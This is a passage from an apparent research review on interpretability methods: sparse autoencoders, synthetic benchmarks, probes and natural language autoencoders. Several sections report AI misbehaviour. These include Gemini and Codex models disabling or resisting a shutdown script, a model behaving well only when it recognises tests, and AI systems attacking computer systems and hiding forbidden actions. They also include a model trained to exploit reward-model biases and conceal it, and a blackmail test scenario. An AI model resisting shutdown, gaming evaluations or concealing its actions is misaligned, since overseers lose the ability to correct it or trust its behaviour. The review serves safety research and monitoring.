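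The researchers had seen the same pattern in real SAEs. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, has an entry that seems to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it detects, is 0.81. But it does not respond to "short". A second entry does, and it contains a small component of the S direction. Removing this second entry had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers first took out the entry's S component, removing the rest had no significant effect.

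They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main entry does not activate at all and a single other entry dominates. However, the measure relies on hand-picked thresholds, and they applied it only to first letters, where the correct answer is easy to check.

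The theorem of Chen and colleagues does not cover such hierarchies. A reader of the theorem would therefore know that they are a risk, but not that the general feature would develop gaps that are easy to miss. The toy experiment shows these gaps directly.

### The wrong number of active entries

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose, directly or through the sparsity penalty, how many entries are active on average. Researchers have usually treated this as a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy with no correct answer. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that there is a correct number when the features are planted, and that choosing too small a number corrupts the dictionary.

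Their smallest experiment used five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE averaging two active entries recovered all five directions. When the average was 1.8, the SAE's directions for the other four features each gained a component along the first feature's direction, even though training had started from the correct dictionary. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative.

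A larger experiment had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With a limit of five active entries, the reconstruction error was 2.73 for the trained SAE and 4.88 for the true dictionary. An SAE with too few active entries cannot represent the whole activation, but it can use correlations to estimate part of what is missing. The paper also proves that, when there are too few active entries, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it.

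This is a problem for the empirics-first strategy because researchers commonly compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity. That measure would lead them to choose a wrong dictionary over the true one, so improving a method's score would not necessarily make it better at finding the true dictionary.

The result is also a problem for theory. For an SAE with 32,768 entries on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, the coherence condition can cover at most 25 active entries. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs of this size on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the SAEs identified known concepts best with around 200 active entries. Below that number, the directions in the dictionary began to overlap sharply, as they had in the toy models when the number was too low. Choosing few enough active entries to stay within the guarantee would probably have produced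 worse features.

The evidence from real models is less clear than the evidence from toy models. In one Gemma layer, the overlap between directions barely changed over a wide range of active-entry counts, so it can rule out counts that are much too low but cannot identify the best one. There may also be no single best count, because some entries may need to be active more often while others are already active too often.

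### Planting thousands of features

Toy models with a handful of features don't show whether SAEs would do better or worse at a realistic scale. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE, which fixes the number of active entries for each activation, recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that fixes only the average number across a batch, recovered 3 of the 3,200. Yet it reproduced about two thirds of the variance in the activations, which researchers might well have taken for success.

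For a dictionary of this size, coherence guarantees cover at most five active entries, so they apply to neither method and could not have distinguished between the two. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. When they made some features much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the three other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

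*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers a standard benchmark with more realistic data. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, many are correlated, and 10,880 of them form hierarchies in which a narrow feature can occur only with its parent. The recommended SAE has 4,096 entries because the designers assume that language models also have more features than any SAE has entries. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses the benchmark to measure recovery, including with a dictionary of the full 16,384 entries.

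No SAE recovered the features well. The best was the Matryoshka SAE, in which the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activation without the rest, so general features tend to come first. Its entries detected their matching features with an F1 score of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples reached 0.974, so the activations did contain the information.

On the same benchmark, a more powerful encoder had the best reconstruction but learned poor features. This encoder, a matching pursuit SAE, chooses its active entries one at a time, subtracting each contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers increased the overlap between the planted directions, its reconstruction improved further, but its recovery of those directions got worse. This may help explain why the five-round encoder of Nelson and colleagues gave the best reconstruction but the least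 stable codes on real activations, although the two encoders differ.

The two synthetic tests gave different results for the Matryoshka SAE, which did best on *SynthSAEBench* but was among the designs that recovered only 7–9% of features in the other test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the feature hierarchies without changing the ranking, so hierarchies seem an unlikely explanation. The difference may come from the dictionary size or the scoring method. Scoring matters even within one benchmark. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the number of active entries that gives the most accurate directions differs from the number that best detects when features are present.

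Researchers can also use planted features to check the scores they use on real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite. Two of them measure how selectively a researcher can remove a concept by switching off entries. When many entries were switched off on Gemma-2-2B, scores on both tests got worse as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Under similar settings on synthetic data, scores on one of the two were also negatively correlated with how well the SAE recovered the planted features. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three training runs each, only 7 of 34 scores could distinguish differences between the designs from noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

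These findings weaken the case for improving SAEs incrementally on such benchmarks, since many of the apparent improvements may be noise. But they do not favour proofs over experiments, because it took experiments to find the faulty scores.

### Training the same method twice

Repeated training does not require inventing features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They paired the entries of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. An entry counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of entries were shared, and for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B the share was 30%.

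Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the entries in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries were hard to interpret, but some were not. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic description of it scored highly, but its similarity to the entry it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10. An interpretable entry will therefore not necessarily appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

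Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on the same language model. But this figure is an average similarity, not a share of features, and the experiments also differed in other ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 42% of entries shared | average similarity of 0.80 |
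| What they compared | encoder and decoder | decoder only |
| Activations of Pythia-160M | output of the sixth MLP | residual stream at layer 8 |
| Dictionary entries | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |

If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80 even though 30% of them fell below the threshold of 0.7. The smaller dictionary probably also raised the figure, since Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between smaller SAEs. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each design and reported the most consistent one. The amount of training data would have the opposite effect, since Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased agreement.

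Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. Differences in tuning may explain the conflict, but neither paper settles the question. Both papers found that common features are generally more stable than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common.

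SAEs need less data to reconstruct well than to learn stable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B came close to the reference in reconstruction after 5 million tokens, but only 2% of features matched under a strict criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The paper also proves that the features converge as data grows, but the proof assumes that they are identifiable and that training finds the best solution. The experiments on repeated training call both assumptions into question.

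SAEs can find the true features and still differ between runs. Song and colleagues planted 80 features and trained SAEs with 160 entries. The average similarity between the planted features and their closest matches was 0.95, but between two runs it was only 0.77. Each run had found nearly all the features but used its spare entries differently. In real models, part of the disagreement may come from the rotation problem. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that unstable features cluster in small subspaces that recur between runs. The runs may find the same subspace but different axes within it.

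Two runs can also easily learn the same absorbed feature, because absorption lowers the training loss. They can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection, which may explain why other researchers had found similar features in neighbouring layers.

Researchers can also build stability into a method. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which require every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations. According to Nelson and colleagues, this makes the dictionary more stable, while Song and colleagues warn that it may limit what the dictionary can represent. The constraint is reasonable, since it keeps directions close to the data. But stability that comes from a constraint is weak evidence that the directions are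 right, because a method that always returned the individual neurons would also be perfectly stable, whatever the network had learned.

Repeated training is still worth doing routinely. A researcher learns more about how far to trust a particular SAE from a second training run than from a theorem whose conditions the SAE does not meet. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds and present SAE features as one approximate decomposition among several.

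### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs would also appear to work on networks that had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input, while others had random embeddings too. As a control, they gave the trained models a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that the activations were unrelated to the text.

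Their main measure was an automatic interpretability score. One language model describes an SAE entry based on examples of text that activate it. A language model then uses this description to judge whether the marked words in other examples activate the entry. In the larger Pythia models, SAEs scored about as well on the random networks as on the trained ones, while the control was close to chance. Explained variance and the cosine similarity between the activations and their reconstructions also did not reliably separate trained from random networks. In the smallest models, the interpretability scores showed a gap, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues for one-layer models.

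A simple measure of complexity, whether each entry responded to one particular word or to many, did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if the network builds more abstract features. In random networks, most entries responded to only one or a few words at every depth.

This suggests that the scores are high because a random network still passes on information about which word it received, and an entry that detects a single word is easy to describe. The SAE's entries may describe such a network accurately, since its activations do contain information about the word. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that random networks can preserve sparse structure in their input and perhaps increase it, but left open which effect matters more in transformers.

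They claim that a high average interpretability score does not show that an SAE has found something the network learned, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. The experiment covers only one family of models and one dataset, but one clear case is enough to show that the score can be misleading.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on real language models by randomising parts of the SAE and leaving the network unchanged. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random initial values. In another, training could change the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial value. In a third, the encoder's weights were random. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. For editing facts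 in the model, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

The version with limited movement can still learn a good deal, so it is only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Still, the results show that an SAE can do well on common tests without learning its directions freely from the data.

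### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition starts from the principle that the best account of a network's mechanisms is the shortest one, whereas SAEs started from a hypothesis about activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their method splits a network's weights into components. These must add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible for any given input (minimality), and each should be as simple as possible, for example by having low rank (simplicity). The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions it can output.

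The toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions shows why all three conditions matter. Its weights form a matrix with two rows and five columns, one column per feature. There are at least three ways to split this matrix:

| Components | Faithful | Components needed for one active feature | Rank of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole matrix | yes | 1 | 2 |
| one per row | yes | usually 2 | 1 |
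| one per column | yes | 1 | 1 |

Splitting the matrix by rows, splitting it by columns and keeping it whole are equally faithful. Splitting by rows does poorly on minimality, and keeping the matrix whole does poorly on simplicity. Only splitting by columns, which gives each feature its own component, does well on all three criteria.

This result depends on sparse inputs. Suppose we score each input by the total rank of the components it needs, where lower is better. If each feature is present 10% of the time, the average score is 0.5 for the split by columns and 0.82 for the whole matrix. If each is present 40% of the time, the averages are 2.0 and 1.84, so the whole matrix is better. The principle of shortest description therefore still requires assumptions about the data, but it makes the method's goal clear.

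Braun and colleagues tested their method on toy networks with known mechanisms rather than proving that the shortest description is unique or that their training procedure finds it. The method recovered individual features from superposition, separated computations that shared neurons, and identified mechanisms spread across layers. An SAE trained on a single layer's activations could not identify these cross-layer mechanisms. But the method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings.

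Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each weight matrix into rank-one components and trained a small function to predict which components an input needs. They then removed the others by random amounts and checked that the output stayed the same. The method recovered the known mechanisms more accurately and worked on slightly larger toy networks.

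*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) extended the approach to transformers. The extended method recovered the expected two-step mechanism in a toy transformer. In GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, it found components related to concepts such as golf and basketball. The second result is much weaker evidence than the first because nobody knows GPT-2's true mechanisms, and the experiments on random networks show that a method can find interpretable parts without finding what the network learned.

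Parameter decomposition falls between the two strategies. Its developers used a principle to choose what the method should optimise, and tests with known answers to find out which version worked better. They made progress without a recovery theorem, although one would still be useful, particularly for networks too large to have known answers.

### How far tests can replace theorems

Theory can explain absorption and the effect of wrong sparsity. In both cases the researchers supplied proofs along with their experiments, and the proofs show that these failures come from the training objective, so more data or longer training will not remove them. But it is hard to do better than experiments for finding failures and comparing designs. Training an SAE on *SynthSAEBench* takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU, and the result applies to the method researchers actually use, rather than a version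 simplified for analysis.

Planted features share the main weakness of the theorems, because someone has to decide what features are like. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a single direction, and they acknowledge that real networks may contain phenomena that nobody has thought to model. Good results on their benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on language models. They argue that poor results are more informative, since an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real network. This argument is mostly convincing, but they also had to guess the number of features, their correlations and how much they overlap. If those guesses make the benchmark harder than reality, a method could fail on it and still work on a language model.

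Synthetic tests have the advantage that their assumptions are easy to change. A researcher who doubts the assumed level of correlation can change it and train again, whereas a theorist may need a new proof. This helps only with assumptions that someone has thought to question. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included hierarchies in their benchmark because earlier work had shown that SAEs struggle with them. That work began with an entry in a real SAE that did not respond to "short" when it should have.

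## Results on practical tasks and the turn to task-driven research

Practical tasks avoid the guesswork of planting features. An SAE that finds the parts a network uses should help researchers with tasks such as detecting dangerous requests, and they can measure whether it helps without knowing the true features. In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with much simpler methods on such tasks. The SAEs mostly did worse, which was one reason the interpretability team at Google DeepMind changed its research strategy.

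### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The simplest competitor to an SAE is a linear probe. To train one, researchers collect texts with and without some property, record the network's activations on them, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. This requires labelled examples, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without labels. A probe should therefore do well on texts that resemble its training examples, but it may fail on others if the direction reflects an accidental difference between the groups.

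In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs do better than linear probes on unfamiliar texts. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chatbot, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. If the entries of an SAE match the concepts a model uses, a classifier that uses only a few entries should detect harmful intent and ignore accidental differences between harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers therefore expected it to generalise better than a linear probe, which can use every dimension of the activation.

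The study used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples from different datasets. Four jailbreaks appeared in the training data and two others only in the test data. Some examples looked harmful but were not, because the prompt only asked the model to count the words in a harmful request or repeat it in capitals.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar test data. Single SAE entries did much worse, even on the training data. Classifiers with about 20 entries fit the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

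Information lost in the SAE's reconstructions explains part of this. When the researchers trained linear probes on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar test examples but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The average reconstruction error does not show this difference.

Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as the real signal. A method with a recovery guarantee might do better if the SAE learned the concepts badly, but even a perfect dictionary would lose to the probe if the model has no compact feature for harmful intent. The test shows that this SAE was the wrong tool for the task, but it doesn't distinguish between these two problems.

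In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on a wide range of datasets. They chose conditions that make ordinary probes struggle, such as few examples, very unequal groups, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but with enough datasets almost any method will do best on some of them. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAEs to a set of standard methods improved results. They could not find a way of combining the two that consistently beat a combination of standard methods alone.

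At first, SAEs also seemed to help find spurious correlations and badly labelled data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that such gains disappeared each time the researchers looked hard for a stronger baseline, even though they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. It also warns that reconstruction loss, which newer SAE designs had improved, may be a poor proxy for usefulness.

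Other groups had similar results on other tasks. Smith and colleagues cite negative findings on removing knowledge from a model and on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The steering result comes from AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. But Bricken and colleagues found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse when they took each entry's highest value anywhere in the prompt, although Smith and colleagues suspect that a more flexible probe would do as well. Another group found SAEs better at detecting personal information, but not when the data were only in English.

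### Finding what nobody was looking for

A linear probe can only find a property that someone has already thought of and labelled, while an SAE can also find properties that no one has. The best evidence for SAEs comes from searches where the researchers did not know what they would find.

In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, for example, one of the best SAE entries for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful one contained only instructions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The cleaning also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed. However, Kantamneni and Engels found similar spurious correlations without an SAE, by looking at which ordinary texts most strongly activated a linear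 probe.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) give more examples in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers have used SAEs to discover that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or thing, and to extract a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. With a related method, they found that a model plans ahead when writing. Nanda and colleagues conclude that SAEs are powerful for open-ended discovery, but that a researcher with a definite question does better to build a dataset for that question.

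A recovery guarantee matters less for this kind of discovery. The entry for question marks was useful because it led the researchers to look at their data, where they could confirm the problem directly. It would have been just as useful even if a second SAE had learned a different dictionary. The guarantee becomes important when researchers want to conclude that something is absent. If no entry in an SAE suggests deception, the model may be honest, or the SAE may have missed the feature. Researchers cannot learn how often SAEs miss features from case studies of successful discoveries.

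### Proxy tasks instead of reconstruction scores

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping for a readable description of any activation. Nanda and colleagues now think they progressed much more slowly than they could have because they judged SAEs by reconstruction accuracy at a given sparsity. The team improved that score and showed that SAEs still worked on the largest models. But in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, they learned little about whether SAEs would ever provide the description they wanted. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody could say what a smaller, non-zero error meant or how small the error had to be. Korznikov and colleagues' tests with planted features later justified this worry.

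Nanda and colleagues propose measuring progress with proxy tasks. Researchers first choose a "North Star", a real goal such as detecting whether a future model is deceiving its developers. They then choose an objective task on current models where success would convince them that they had come closer to that goal. Reducing reconstruction error does not qualify as a proxy task because it has no clear connection to such a goal.

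Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose existing alignment tests measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for this evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector could also have contained concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues doubt this, but say researchers have to check for it.

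SAEs did not beat the simple steering vector in that audit, although researchers had worked on SAEs partly in the hope that they would find cleaner directions for such concepts. Nanda (2025) used the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for tying research to concrete tasks. It is a single case, but an important one, because Anthropic was deciding whether it could trust its safety tests before releasing a model.

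Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations. In later work by another group, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

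The programme still allows research driven by curiosity, but only for a limited time. Researchers may explore a setting that interests them, and the team aims to know within about two weeks whether a direction is promising. When the time is up, they should show that their insight helps with some task, which they may choose after exploring. If they can't, they may extend the time once. Nanda and colleagues accept that some research, such as developing new architectures, needs longer. Proving a recovery theorem would presumably need longer too, since a half-finished proof wouldn't help with any task.

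Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Nanda and colleagues therefore tell researchers to keep looking for ways a task could diverge from the goal, and to replace it when it does. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

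### How this differs from improving decompositions by experiment

Task-driven research is empirical, but it differs from the empirics-first strategy for designing decomposition methods. The work on SAEs in 2024 was already empirics-first, since researchers tried new designs and kept those with better scores. Nanda and colleagues object to those scores and no longer assume that the answer will be a decomposition.

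A second project in the March 2025 report shows the difference. Smith and colleagues noticed that some SAE entries were active on more than 10% of tokens (words or parts of words) and were often hard to interpret. The usual sparsity penalty allows this because it depends only on the average number of active entries. If *p_i* is the share of tokens on which entry *i* is active, they replaced the penalty with one of the form

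$$\sum_i p_i \left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right),$$

where *p*₀ sets the frequency at which the second term becomes important. Two entries that are each active on 5% of tokens cost the same under the old penalty as one entry that is active on 10% and another that never is. With *p*₀ at 10%, the first pair costs 0.15 and the second 0.20, so training now favours spreading the activity out.

The change removed most of the very frequent entries but made reconstruction slightly worse. Interpretability stayed about the same or improved when the researchers gave frequent entries more weight in the average. Without this weighting, an SAE could score well by having many simple entries that are almost never active, even if a few unreadable entries did most of the reconstruction.

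This is a good example of experiment-first design. The researchers saw a flaw, worked out which part of the objective allowed it, and fixed it without a recovery theorem. A task-driven researcher would still ask whether the improved SAE can do anything a probe cannot.

The two approaches can also work together. Smith and colleagues think SAE researchers should spend less effort on reconstruction scores and more on the flaws that limit SAEs in practical tasks. They cite the Matryoshka SAE, which reduces feature absorption, as a promising example. Nanda and colleagues, who favor task-driven research, would welcome a complex method derived from theory if it verifiably did better on an important task. Under their approach, however, a recovery proof alone would not justify further work on a method.

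They also do not consider toy models or very small language models useful by default, although these are the settings in which theorists can most easily test their results. They want a stronger justification for such projects because they think the findings may be quirks that do not carry over. This seems too strict for decomposition methods. Toy models explained why feature absorption happens and why a wrong dictionary can get a better reconstruction score than the correct one, and both problems affect SAEs on real language models.

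### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this had changed substantially over the previous year. The team now gives more weight to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think and generalise at levels of description other than individual components.

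Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what Anthropic needs. One is that researchers may become less able to catch problems reliably by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers therefore need ways to monitor activations directly.

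Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. Anthropic has to find out why this happened and explain it publicly, and the answer often depends on what happened inside the model when it acted. The team also wants to predict how future training will affect a model's alignment.

Full decomposition may still be possible, and proofs may still help achieve it, since a company with urgent problems may reasonably set aside a promising long-term project. The update is better evidence about the demand for interpretability than about which methods recover the right parts. How much such deadlines should determine where researchers put their effort is a separate question.

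Lindsey's team and Nanda's also work differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. His team tends to start from a strange behaviour and try many tools until someone understands it. Nanda and colleagues consider the team unusually successful at this, but still advise most researchers to use stricter limits.

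### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that drops the dictionary altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an activation in ordinary text. Kantamneni had earlier led the study of sparse probing. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer *V* receives an activation *h* and writes an explanation *z* of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor *R* receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to minimise

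$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2 \right].$$

The researchers first train both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries of the text that produced each activation. After this stage, the NLA explains roughly 30–40% of the variance in the activations. They then train the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a better reconstruction. Full training raises the explained variance to 60–80%.

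There is no recovery guarantee, and the objective alone could not provide one. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "mouse" for "rabbit" and "rabbit" for "mouse", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstruction would be just as good, but the text would mislead a human reader. More generally, for any one-to-one relabelling π of texts, the pair π∘*V* and *R*∘π⁻¹ has the same reconstruction error as *V* and *R*. This is the rotation problem again, with texts in place of directions. Initial training on summaries, and a penalty for moving too far from that starting point, keep the words close to their usual meaning. In early experiments without this training, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstruction improved.

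To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the information does not depend much on exact wording. Paraphrasing might miss a code that consistently swaps meanings, but other tests make large swaps unlikely. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When they added enough of this difference, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

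The most convincing evidence comes from cases where researchers could independently check what the NLA suggested. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations mentioned the language long before the model used it, which suggested that the model had inferred from weak clues that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

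It is harder to check whether a model recognises a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations from 50 random points in each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any explanation mentioned a test. The rate of such responses exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of these the model never mentioned a test in its own output. On ordinary coding conversations the rate was 4% (2 of 50). With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, so a rate only slightly above 5% is weak evidence that the model recognised an evaluation. Changing the conditions gave better evidence. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measured rate, steering it away lowered the rate, and making prompts more realistic never raised it.

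However, the explanations contain many false statements. For instance, an NLA's explanation may include the claim that a text names a particular historical source when the text is only about the same period. Training improved the reconstruction but did not reduce the rate of such errors. Claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several points in the text. But the researchers could measure reliability only for claims about the input. The claims that matter for safety are about a model's reasoning, and nobody can check those in the same way.

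The NLA also missed some of the model's suspicions that it was being tested. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's explanations mentioned this suspicion less often than the model's own output did. Even explanations from points right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with SAEs on a full audit, in which an AI agent had to find the cause of strange behaviour in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier researchers had trained this model on documents about a fictional study that listed 52 biases of reward models (models that score answers during training). They had then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. With an NLA, the agent could find the cause without access to the training data, but SAEs did not reliably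 help in any configuration. The SAEs had entries for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

This result weakens the case for SAEs as tools of discovery, at least for concepts that are rare in their training data. In earlier work, agents did succeed with an SAE whose training data included the fictional documents. But the comparison also favoured the NLA, because its two models started as copies of the altered Haiku and so already had traces of the fictional study in their weights. The verbalizer's answer may have come from those weights instead of from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer can infer more than an activation contains, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which claim. This may not matter to an auditor, since the answer was correct and the agent could follow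 it up, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the activation represents.

Simple baselines also did well here. When the agent could search the text from the first stage of training, it usually found the fictional study almost at once, and the NLA didn't help further. The researchers also used NLAs as a starting point for models that answer specific questions about activations. Training a model to reproduce the words that came before an activation takes less compute and was often about as good.

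The NLA gives some support to task-driven research, because researchers built it without a guarantee and within months it had helped them find a real fault in training data. The drawback is that they can trust its output only where they can check it another way. A recovery guarantee would be most valuable where no such check exists, but neither NLAs nor current SAEs have a guarantee that applies.

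### Objections to task-driven research

Some researchers worry that asking how each project will be useful steers people away from the most important discoveries. One critic argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and the theory of evolution would change the world, and might never have started if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The critic was mainly addressing other parts of AI safety, and considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than them.

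Other researchers replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that AI safety does not need a complete theory of intelligence to reduce risk substantially. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want some of the field to pursue it, though they disagree about how much. But they think many researchers already prefer such work because it is enjoyable, so the next person to choose a project should probably choose a more practical one.

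The examples of Newton and Darwin are also selected with hindsight, since nobody remembers the people whose curiosity led nowhere. Even if the objection is right, it does not favour theory over experiment. Theorists can have a definite goal set in advance, such as proving that an SAE recovers the true features, and experimenters can explore a strange behaviour without a plan, which is the kind of research the critic wants to protect. The objection supports leaving room for both proofs and experiments whose rewards are uncertain.

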